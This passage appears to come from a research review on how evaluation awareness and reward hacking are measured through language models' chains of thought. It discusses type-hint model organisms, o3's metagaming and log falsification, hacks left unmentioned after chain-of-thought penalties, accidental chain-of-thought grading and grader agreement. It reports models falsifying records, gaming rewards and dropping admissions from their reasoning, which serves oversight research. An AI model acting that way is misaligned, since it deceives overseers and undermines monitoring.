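The researchers didn't check the grader against human readers, but they ran a second grader with looser instructions on the unsteered outputs. It gave positive scores to 57.6% of Olmo 3 7B's outputs, compared with 3.2% for the stricter grader. The researchers read 80 outputs, from four models, that the looser grader had scored highly and the stricter one had scored zero. Only four contained explicit language about evaluation. Most of the others discussed the model's assigned role or its instructions, so in this case the higher count was mostly wrong.

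### Models trained to reveal what they recognise

To find awareness that affects behaviour without appearing in the text, researchers need a behaviour that depends on recognising a test and on little else. Refusing a harmful request is unsuitable because a model might refuse for many reasons. Researchers can instead train a harmless habit into the model.

In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua studied a version of Nemotron that had been trained on fictional documents so that it would add Python type hints in tests but not in real use. Type hints label the kind of data a piece of code expects. Even with its reasoning switched off, the model added them more often when the prompt suggested it was being tested. Reasoning still appeared in 17% of these responses, which the researchers discarded.

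Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), kept the reasoning on but resampled parts of it until they detected no statement of evaluation awareness. They then compared matched test-like and real-use contexts. Their Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like contexts. In a smaller replication with a Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points.

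Counting mentions would give a lower bound of zero in these runs. Sampling error aside, the type hints show that the context changed the code in at least 7.0% of the test-like runs for one model and 65.3% for the other. But training may have created little more than a reflex linking test-like cues to type hints. The result also depends on the detector having caught every mention. The study therefore shows that a model can act on signs of a test without writing about them, but it doesn't show how often models without this training do so.

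Montoya and colleagues' linear probes, trained on non-coding prompts, still worked on the resampled text, with AUROCs of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. A more demanding experiment was less successful. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. On MMLU it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of answers. In a graded sample, its reasoning mentioned an exam-style question 17% of the time and never mentioned that anyone intended to evaluate it.

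The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. None of the three methods was reliable:

- The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts.
- The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717.
- Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.632.

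A probe built from the same 16 pairs as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Steering with the probe's direction raised the symbol's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. In both studies, steering with the direction changed what the model wrote, even though the direction didn't predict it.

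These results probably differ from the earlier probe results partly because the tasks differ. Telling benchmark prompts from ordinary requests is easier than telling which prompts within one benchmark a model has recognised, but the second task is what matters for finding unstated awareness in a particular run.

The symbol is an imperfect label too. Donnelly and colleagues found that its use depended mostly on whether the prompt looked like an exam question. On two sets of agent tasks, it appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt said that the model was being evaluated. Some of the probes' errors may therefore be cases where the symbol was absent despite a suspicion, or present only because of a quiz format.

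### Mentions that barely change the answer

A model can also mention being tested without changing its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whose study Donnelly and colleagues cite as evidence of small effects, tested eight open-weight reasoning models on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a sentence about being tested into chains of thought that had none, or cut such sentences out, and had the model continue from there. For comparison, they inserted other remarks about the model's own thinking.

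Inserting a sentence a third of the way through made almost no difference, and removing one made only a small difference. In a model's untouched runs, answers with and without a mention of the test differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Inserting a sentence at the start had more effect, moving answers to political questions 11.3 points towards a noncommittal position. This fits the possibility that models often settle on an answer early, as R1 did on easy questions, and remark on the test afterwards.

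But the experiment measures the effect of the sentence, not the effect of the awareness. Deleting the sentence leaves the prompt in place, along with anything the model has already registered from it. The models often wrote a new remark about testing after the researchers had removed the old one. If a model was aware of the test in both conditions, we would expect similar answers even if the awareness had a large effect. The result is therefore compatible with that of Montoya and colleagues.

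Averages can also hide opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes two kinds of mention that a single count of "awareness" would combine. Qwen3-32B sometimes suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes a test of its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case, depending on the steering applied. This is a correlation, and the requests that prompt each suspicion may differ.

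Stating a suspicion of being tested may also affect behaviour more in some models than in others. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering a specially trained model increased its test-like behaviour without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. When the model did state its suspicion, this seemed to reinforce the change in behaviour.

### Removing the words and the neurons behind them

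Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested whether a model refuses harmful requests because it has written that it may be in a test. In QwQ-32B, they ranked nearly 1.8 million neurons, each a single number inside one of the network's layers, by how differently they behaved in sentences about being tested and in the rest of the same chains of thought. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average values in the other sentences.

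Across QwQ and three versions of Olmo 3, the rate of stated awareness ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%. Holding 5,000 neurons in this way reduced it to at most 1.4%, while holding random neurons had little effect. In QwQ, refusals also fell, but not in proportion to mentions of awareness. On a set of harmful agent tasks, holding 1,000 neurons removed many of the mentions but left refusals nearly unchanged. Refusals kept falling as the researchers held more neurons, even though hardly any mentions remained.

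Feng and colleagues also looked at questions where QwQ didn't mention a test with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Fewer mentions of a test can't explain that fall, since QwQ made none on these questions even without the intervention.

Part of the explanation is that the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. The researchers repeated the intervention while preserving that push. If *A* is the refusal rate without any intervention, *B* the rate with the plain one and *C* the rate with the push preserved, the total fall is

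A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The second term, the effect of the direct push, accounted for 48–57% of the fall. The researchers split the rest by whether the original chain of thought had mentioned a test. Runs with a mention contributed 4–10% of the total fall, and runs without one contributed 39–47%, through unstated awareness or some other internal change.

The 4–10% is small partly because only about a tenth of QwQ's runs on this benchmark contained a mention. But those runs also accounted for a broadly similar share of *A* − *C*, so refusals seem to have fallen about as much per run with a mention to remove as without one. The estimate is imprecise and covers one model and one kind of behaviour.

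The direct push is also a problem for steering experiments. The direction used to steer a model away from "being tested" can overlap with a direction for refusal, in which case steering could reduce refusals directly. A fall in refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had been refusing because it suspected a test.

### Why a count of mentions can't bound use

If the grader is accurate and few statements are empty, a mention rate of 30% means that the model tracked the possibility of a test in at least 30% of runs. Tracking can rise even as mentions fall. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of test contexts when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

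The same 30% sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often the model used the suspicion. The model might have given the same answer in every one of those runs without it. A test-like context can also change what a model does without a detected mention, as it did to the code in about two-thirds of the resampled runs of Montoya and colleagues' Qwen3.5 model, where no mentions were detected.

To find a lower bound on how much a model uses its suspicion that it is being tested, researchers have to change that suspicion and compare the model's behaviour, as they do with planted hints. The comparison gives a lower bound only if nothing else that affects the behaviour changes. Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought may leave the suspicion in place, and steering the model or holding neurons fixed may change the behaviour directly.

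## When training changes what a model writes

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and often run the same tests on each copy. Training can change how often the model detects that it is being tested, and also how readily it writes this down. A later checkpoint may therefore mention testing more often than an earlier one without detecting it more often.

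Leave false flags and empty statements aside for now. The flagged rate is then *t*, the share of cases in which the model tracked the factor, multiplied by *w*, the share of those cases that the grader ends up flagging (the verbalization rate times the grader's sensitivity). Between a first and a second checkpoint,

flagged₂ / flagged₁ = (t₂ / t₁) · (w₂ / w₁)

If the flagged rate doubles, the model may be tracking the factor twice as often. It may also be tracking the factor as often as before but writing about it twice as often, or using words that the grader is twice as likely to catch.

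### More talk of tests in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of alignment, such as whether a model falsifies records under pressure. The training itself didn't include any alignment tests.

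On hard engineering tasks, the count of mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero throughout. Metagaming, the broader category of reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's scenario, rose on both kinds of test. A developer who counted only mentions of alignment tests would have missed that o3 was writing more about how someone might score its work on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since on one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

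If the grader was accurate, 20.6% is a fair lower bound on how often the late checkpoint suspected an alignment test, and 2% is a lower bound for the early one. But the gap between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the change. The early checkpoint might have suspected a test in 30% of runs and mentioned it in one in fifteen of those. Then tracking could have fallen while mentions rose tenfold. To be sure that tracking rose, we need to know that the early rate was below 20.6%. That holds if the early checkpoint's text revealed more than 9.7% of its suspicions (*w* > 2/20.6). Reasoning models mention planted hints more often than that, so a real rise is likely, though a suspicion isn't the same as a hint.

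Another test shows how much a model's mentions of a fact can vary even when the prompt always states that fact. The prompt tells o3 that it is in an evaluation. In the usual version, scoring above a threshold blocks the model's deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of "evaluation awareness" and found that awareness rose significantly over training only in the first version. Since both prompts mentioned the evaluation, o3 presumably registered it in both. Training seems to have increased how often o3 brought up the evaluation when it mattered to a decision, an increase that a count from the second version would have missed.

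When a model wrote more about oversight, its behaviour didn't reliably get better or worse either. In a test where it could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, o3 reasoned about a growing range of possible monitors and rewards, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started.

### Words that changed their meaning

A grader can also become less accurate as the model's vocabulary changes. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this stage of o3's training but later became more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to whatever was judging the model. "Scoreboard" is harder to notice than odd words such as "overshadows", which sometimes turn up in garbled reasoning, because it can pass for an ordinary part of the task. This helps explain why the researchers had to read so much by hand to find these uses.

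Suppose that in 40% of runs at both checkpoints, a model states a suspicion that it is being graded. At the first checkpoint it writes about "tests" and "evaluations", and the grader that flags these statements catches 80% of them. At the second it has switched partly to "watchers", and the grader catches 40%. The flagged rate falls from 32% to 16% of runs, although the model noticed and wrote no less than before.

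Adding the new words to a search list creates the opposite problem. In an early checkpoint's chain of thought, "scoreboard" may refer to a scoreboard in the game the model is playing, so the search would return false positives from early checkpoints and genuine mentions from late ones. A grader therefore needs separate error rates for each checkpoint, measured on that checkpoint's text.

The meaning of names can drift in the same way. METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they studied most closely, the name appeared more often than "OpenAI". If a model writes that something looks like a Redwood test,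 a grader who takes this literally might record a mistaken belief about who is running the test, when the phrase may only mean that it looks like a safety test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that such text always expresses one clear belief. In one run, o3 speculated that a language model might be scoring how believable its answer was. O3 called this process "the evaluation", then wrote that "the training environment" might check for certain keywords. This is good evidence that the model was considering how something would score it, but poor evidence about whether it thought it was being tested or trained. A model can also correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions.

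The researchers defined metagaming so that a grader doesn't have to settle these questions. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether it is in training, a test or real use. This definition makes labelling easier, but the metagaming rate is then a lower bound on how often the model considered grading or oversight. If the rate is 20%, the model may have believed it was in a test in far fewer than 20% of runs.

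The same applies to the rates OpenAI confirmed by hand in Codex and ChatGPT traffic, which are minimums for metagaming, not for suspicion of a test. None of the confirmed samples showed awareness that the model was in real use. The two rates come from different models and use different units, so the higher ChatGPT figure doesn't mean metagaming was more common there.

### A fall with two explanations

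In another test, called Log Falsification, the model has to record values that exceed a required limit, and the prompt pushes it hard towards a goal that honest records would hinder. At the end of the ability training, o3 took misaligned actions in 95.2% of runs and metagamed in 54.9%. After alignment training, these rates were 0.7% and 2.7% in the model OpenAI deployed.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two explanations, and say they are still working on ways to tell them apart. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, so that it records the true values without thinking about who might check. Or it may have learned that graders want honest logs, and still reason about what a grader wants but no longer write that reasoning down. In either case the model would keep honest logs and rarely mention graders, so its actions and text can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

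The earlier figures limit the second explanation. Since 95.2% and 54.9% add up to more than 100%, at least 50.1% of the late-training runs contained both metagaming and a misaligned action. Thinking about oversight therefore didn't keep the model honest at that point. If it did keep the model honest after alignment training, the training must have changed what the model expected graders to reward as well as what it wrote. Such a change is plausible because, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out, adjusting a guess about what earns reward may be easier for a model than adopting the intended motives.

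A third possibility, between these two, is that the model still detects that the scenario looks staged but writes less about being caught because it has settled on keeping honest records and has less to deliberate about. The evaluation test with the reversed threshold fits this explanation, because there too the model mentioned the evaluation more often only when it had a reason to cheat.

Tracking fell if the deployed model's true rate is below the late checkpoint's, which was at least 54.9%. This is guaranteed if *w* for the deployed model is above 2.7/54.9, or 4.9%. If the grader found written evidence in at least one in twenty of the cases where the deployed model considered oversight, then the model was considering it less often than the late checkpoint. That threshold is low, but we can't rule out a lower *w*, because Claude Opus 4.6 never stated any awareness on seven tests where Anthropic's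 internal measure found it in more than 5% of transcripts.

Results on other tests make it less likely that the model learned a general habit of not writing about graders. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell between the late checkpoint and the deployed model, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the evaluation test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model could still have learned to avoid writing about graders only in situations that resembled its alignment training.

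Changing the model's beliefs should separate the explanations better. If o3 records true values because it should, then persuading it that graders reward false ones ought to make little difference. If it records them for the reward, it should switch to false ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI later took this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), instilling opposing beliefs in a model to measure how far it seeks reward.

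### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Nobody knows whether o3 learned to leave things out of its written reasoning, but a model Google trained probably did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They use it to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

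The shortcuts are reward hacks, meaning solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and they have three different denominators:

- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over training, relative to their starting level.
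- Hacking-related terminology became 61% less frequent, also relative to its starting level.
- The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. These are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions.

Take 100 hacks at the start, and suppose that the number of hacks rose as much as the solution features did.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
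|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11.2 | 45.9 | About four times as many |

Anyone who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have concluded that hacking had fallen by a tenth. Dividing by an outdated verbalization rate doesn't correct the error. At the starting rate of 88.8%, the later count of 80.1 mentions implies 90 hacks, compared with the 126 in the table. Both counts of mentions are still valid lower bounds on the number of hacks at their checkpoints, but they fell while hacking rose.

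The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, and it can't also be the fall in the number of hacks that the model mentioned. If mentioned hacks had fallen by 61%, the 88.8 would have shrunk to about 35. Those would make up 63.6% of all hacks at the end, so the total would be about 54. Hacking would have almost halved, which contradicts the 26% rise in hack-like features. The model can discuss a hack with fewer of these terms, and it can use them when it considers a hack and rejects it. A reader who took the fall in terminology as a fall in hacking would have made a much larger mistake than one who counted hacks by their mentions.

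Unlike the o3 study, Google's had a comparison run. It was similar, but the developers had removed the scoring system's access to the reasoning, and hack-related statements stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from one pair of runs. The shares of silent hacks also depend on how well Google could recognise a hack from the solution alone. If Google wrongly counted an innocent solution as a hack, that solution would usually look like a silent hack, because the model would have had no hack to mention.

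### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI ran an automated system for detecting such mistakes on its past training runs and found that it had made a similar one with models it had already released. During some of these models' reinforcement learning, the language models that scored their work could also read their chains of thought. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done substantial damage. Redwood Research read an early draft of OpenAI's write-up and published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

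OpenAI had two main arguments. First, letting the graders read the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. Second, the models' monitorability score, from the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected.

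Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news alone would have caused. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect. The review's main question was whether a small, targeted effect would have shown up, and it probably wouldn't have.

In the review's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marks down only those runs. Over time the model learns to stop mentioning such goals. The average scores would hardly change. The monitorability score wouldn't change, because it measures how well a reader can follow other aspects of the model's behaviour, and the model would still reason about those as openly as before.

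OpenAI's check on the graders wasn't sensitive enough to exclude this. It found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If those two graders disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. Redwood proposed measuring the effect more directly, by dividing the average difference in reward between graders with and without access by the standard deviation of the reward.

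The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so in the example the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 runs in a million. The review prints this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. Such a small share could still matter because the training is so large. Redwood roughly guesses that it totals ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in a million is 150 million tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the score in 1% of affected runs instead of 0.1%, the figure would be 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks that even a tiny fraction of the training might exceed the amount used in nearly all published research on how fast such pressure spoils the reasoning. The corrected figure weakens that argument for the 0.1% example, but the total is too uncertain to dismiss it.

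OpenAI's experiments address the worry about scale better. OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought and checked whether certain properties changed, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had examined, but a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound confident.

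Detecting the loss of a rare statement requires many rationales. If a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of runs, researchers need about 3,000 rationales to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. To show that the statements had disappeared, they might need six examples from the earlier checkpoint and none from the later one, since five and none would fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. They would therefore need around 6,000 rationales from each checkpoint and a grader that wrongly flags far fewer than one rationale in a thousand.

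Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the accident taught these models to hide misaligned goals or similarly worrying things. Even if it had, Redwood expected the chain of thought to remain useful for catching harmful actions. Researchers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which is the more serious loss when counting mentions, because a count of zero after such training could mean either that the model never had the goal or that it no longer writes about it.

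Other developers have had the same problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute found that spontaneous mentions of testing fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 while recognition rose. The exposure may have contributed to the fall, but comparing two finished models can't separate its effect from those of other changes between them.

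### Silence without a penalty

Training can change a model's chain of thought even when no grader reads it. Developers sometimes train a new model on text from an older one, and the new model may inherit the older one's omissions. Rewarding or penalising final answers can also change the chain of thought, since the same network writes both. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these two indirect routes matter more than OpenAI's accident.

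Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found a difference that may have a similar cause. They told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning matched its hacking in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one. This common penalty discourages a model from drifting too far from its original word probabilities. One possible reason for the difference is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such sentences, while the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty on the cheating itself. Two runs can't establish this, but a developer who added a KL penalty for ordinary technical reasons could end up with a model that cheats just as much and mentions it less.

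OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at two abilities that make omissions easier. One is solving problems without written reasoning, which improved as base models got better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The other is controlling the content of the chain of thought, which reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that can leave something out won't necessarily do so. Even so, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The mention rate could therefore stay the same across several generations of models even as they track more.

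### Comparing two checkpoints

Researchers have to keep the prompts, the sampling settings and the part of the output they examine the same before they can treat a change in mentions as a change in what the model tracks. They also need to know the sensitivity and specificity, at each checkpoint, of the grader that counts mentions. If the model starts using a new word for "grader", the count may miss it, and the resulting drop can look like a change in what the model tracks.

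That establishes a change in what the model writes. To show a change in what it tracks, researchers also need a measure at both checkpoints that doesn't depend on the model's words. Google could inspect the solutions for hacks. With planted hints, researchers can check how often the hint changes the answer and calculate a new verbalization rate each time. If the model now follows the hint in 40% of runs instead of 20%, and mentions it in 5% of runs at both checkpoints, the verbalization rate has fallen from 25% to 12.5%. Counting only the mentions would miss that the model's use of the hint has doubled.

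A model's suspicion that it is being tested leaves no such trace in the answer, so the outside measure has to come from the model's activations or from experiments that change its beliefs. Training changes activations too, so a probe that worked on an early checkpoint may fail on a later one. The failure may be systematic if the developers have trained the model against that probe, since the model can learn to avoid detection in its activations as well as in its text.

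Researchers also need to know what the reward depended on. If any grader could read the reasoning, a fall in mentions is weak evidence of a fall in tracking, even if the count is accurate. Comparison with a matched run in which no grader sees the reasoning, like Google's, shows how much of the fall came from graders seeing it. The comparison doesn't remove the effects of KL penalties, inherited text or spillover, which may be present in both runs.

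These checks are easier to build while models still write about the things researchers want to detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are validating other methods of detecting metagaming against the metagaming that o3 and its successors write down. If a method misses metagaming that a model describes openly, researchers have little reason to trust it on a later checkpoint that no longer mentions metagaming.

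## Three graders on the same 10,276 rationales

Nearly every rate reported so far comes from a single grader, and a different grader might have produced a different rate from the same text. Young tested this by running three graders on 10,276 rationales from twelve open-weight reasoning models. The first grader classified 74.4% of the rationales as acknowledging a planted hint, the second 82.6% and the third 69.7%.

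Young ran the basic hint test on 498 multiple-choice questions and kept the runs in which the answer changed to the hinted one. The test used five kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had also used: a professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, metadata, the grading system's expected answer, and unauthorised access. Researchers call the professor's opinion a sycophancy hint because it tests whether a model defers to other people's views.

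Sampling error can't explain the gap between the second and third graders. The 95% confidence interval around each of their rates is less than two percentage points wide, and the rates are 12.9 points apart.

### A mention or a reason

The first grader is a list of word patterns. It counts a rationale as acknowledging the hint if the text contains a phrase such as "Stanford professor", "previous conversation" or "string match". This takes almost no compute, but it misses hints that the model describes in unexpected words.

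The second grader, which Young calls the pipeline, starts with the same patterns. It sends any rationale without a match to three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decide by majority vote. The third grader is Claude Sonnet 4, which read all 10,276 rationales for $48.99.

Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), includes the instructions for the language models. The three voters and Sonnet got the same question, whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning the reasoning depended on it to reach the answer. They were supposed to answer no if the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently.

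Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, so the first two graders return yes. Sonnet may return no, because the model presents the chemistry as its reason. The pipeline therefore mixes two standards, since it accepts any mention that matches a pattern but, when nothing matches, checks whether the hint served as a reason.

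As with religion in the loan decisions, mentioning the suggestion is enough for a lower bound on tracking, but it doesn't amount to acknowledging that the suggestion was used. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so the statement that it reached B independently is probably false in most of these runs. Sonnet's stricter standard is better for estimating how often a reader would learn why the answer changed. Arcuschin and colleagues' rule for loan decisions falls between the two, because it counts an explicit dismissal but not a bare repetition.

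Young attributes the gap between graders to these different standards rather than to measurement error. That explains most of the disagreement about the professor hint, but it can't explain all of the disagreement elsewhere. Across the five hints, the pipeline rejected 1,791 rationales. None matched a pattern, so the three voters judged them all by the same instructions as Sonnet. Sonnet accepted 722 (40%). In each of those cases, either the voters or Sonnet misapplied the shared standard, or they saw different text.

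The graders often saw different text. Young cut each rationale to 4,000 characters for the voters, while Sonnet got up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. At roughly four characters of English per token, the voters saw about 1,000 tokens. The typical rationale was longer than that in most of the twelve models, so some acknowledgments may have been in the part that only Sonnet saw. Sonnet could also be too generous. In one of Young's examples, a model chose the option that best fitted "the expected format", and Sonnet counted this as a reference to the answer key in the metadata, though a person might well disagree.

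It's also unclear how much the three voters contributed. Young's rates by model imply that the patterns alone flagged 74.4% of the rationales, but the rates by type of hint imply 81.9%. The voters therefore added either about 840 acknowledgments or only about 70. If the smaller number is right, the full pipeline gave nearly the same results as the patterns alone.

### Rates and rankings by model

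The pipeline's rates range from 37.1% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, and Sonnet's range from 39.7% for Seed to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The gap between the two graders is 2.6 points for Seed and 30.6 points for Qwen. DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, scores 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and the version of R1 may have differed, so the grader may not be the only reason for the higher figures.

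Changing the grader also changes which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve when the pipeline grades and seventh when Sonnet does, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These shifts are hard to reconcile with *Lie to Me*'s description of the rankings as stable. The rank correlation between the two graders is 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

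Qwen's fall comes largely from the professor hint. Under Sonnet's grading, Qwen gave the professor's opinion as a reason in only 24.2% of the cases where it followed the hint, compared with 96.4% for the grading-system hint. A model's overall rate therefore depends on which hints it followed. If each type of hint counts equally, Qwen ranks third instead of seventh under the same grader.

The rate of acknowledgment also depends on which part of the output the grader reads. With a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers, averaged over the models. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. The system prompt told the models to give the final answer as a single letter, so a model that obeyed would score zero on its final answers. Young interprets the gap differently, as models suppressing in their answers what they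 had recognised in their reasoning.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders can report the same rate while flagging different rationales, so comparing rates doesn't show whether they agree on individual rationales. The simplest measure of that is raw agreement, the share of rationales that both graders label the same way. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two graders that each labeled a random 90% of rationales "yes" would agree on 82%.

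Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says yes, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. A negative value is worse than chance. For the professor hint, Young's counts are:

| | Sonnet says yes | Sonnet says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline says yes** | 1,095 | 883 |
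| **Pipeline says no** | 2 | 54 |

The graders agree on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 rationales, which is 56.5%. The pipeline says yes to 97.2% of them and Sonnet to 53.9%. If their labels were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.972 × 0.539 of the rationales and both would say no to 0.028 × 0.461, so

p_e = 0.524 + 0.013 = 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The pipeline and Sonnet agree barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06), but in 883 of their 885 disagreements, the pipeline marks an acknowledgment and Sonnet does not. McNemar's test rules out chance as the reason for such a lopsided split. Sonnet's acknowledgments are very nearly a subset of the pipeline's, as we would expect if the pipeline counts any mention and Sonnet counts only mentions that serve as reasons.

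The highest kappa two graders can reach depends on how many yes grades each gives. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this maximum alongside kappa. The pipeline counted 1,978 acknowledgments and Sonnet counted 1,097, so the two could agree on at most 1,153 rationales. They agreed on 1,149. The observed kappa of 0.06 is therefore close to the maximum of 0.064.

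| Hint | Cases | Pipeline says yes | Sonnet says yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |

The grading-system hint has the highest kappa and the smallest gap in rates, but its disagreements are harder to explain. The pipeline alone accepted 313 rationales, and Sonnet alone accepted 230. These mostly cancel out in the totals, so the rates differ by only 2.9 points. Reporting only the rates would make the graders look nearly interchangeable, even though they disagree on about a fifth of the rationales. The maximum kappa given these rates is 0.91, far above the observed 0.42.

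### When the label is rare

Raw agreement is least informative when a label is rare, as mentions of being tested often are. Suppose two graders read 1,000 rationales and each flags ten, with no overlap. They agree on 980 rationales, or 98%, without agreeing on a single mention. Kappa is −0.01, about the level expected by chance. If both graders flag five of the same rationales, raw agreement rises only to 99%, while kappa rises to 0.49.

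Kappa can mislead in the other direction. Kowalska and colleagues describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. Both said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed about seven. Their agreement was 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the vets agreed on 27 yeses and 26 noes, still with seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa was lower in the original data because chance agreement was much higher when almost every dog passed.

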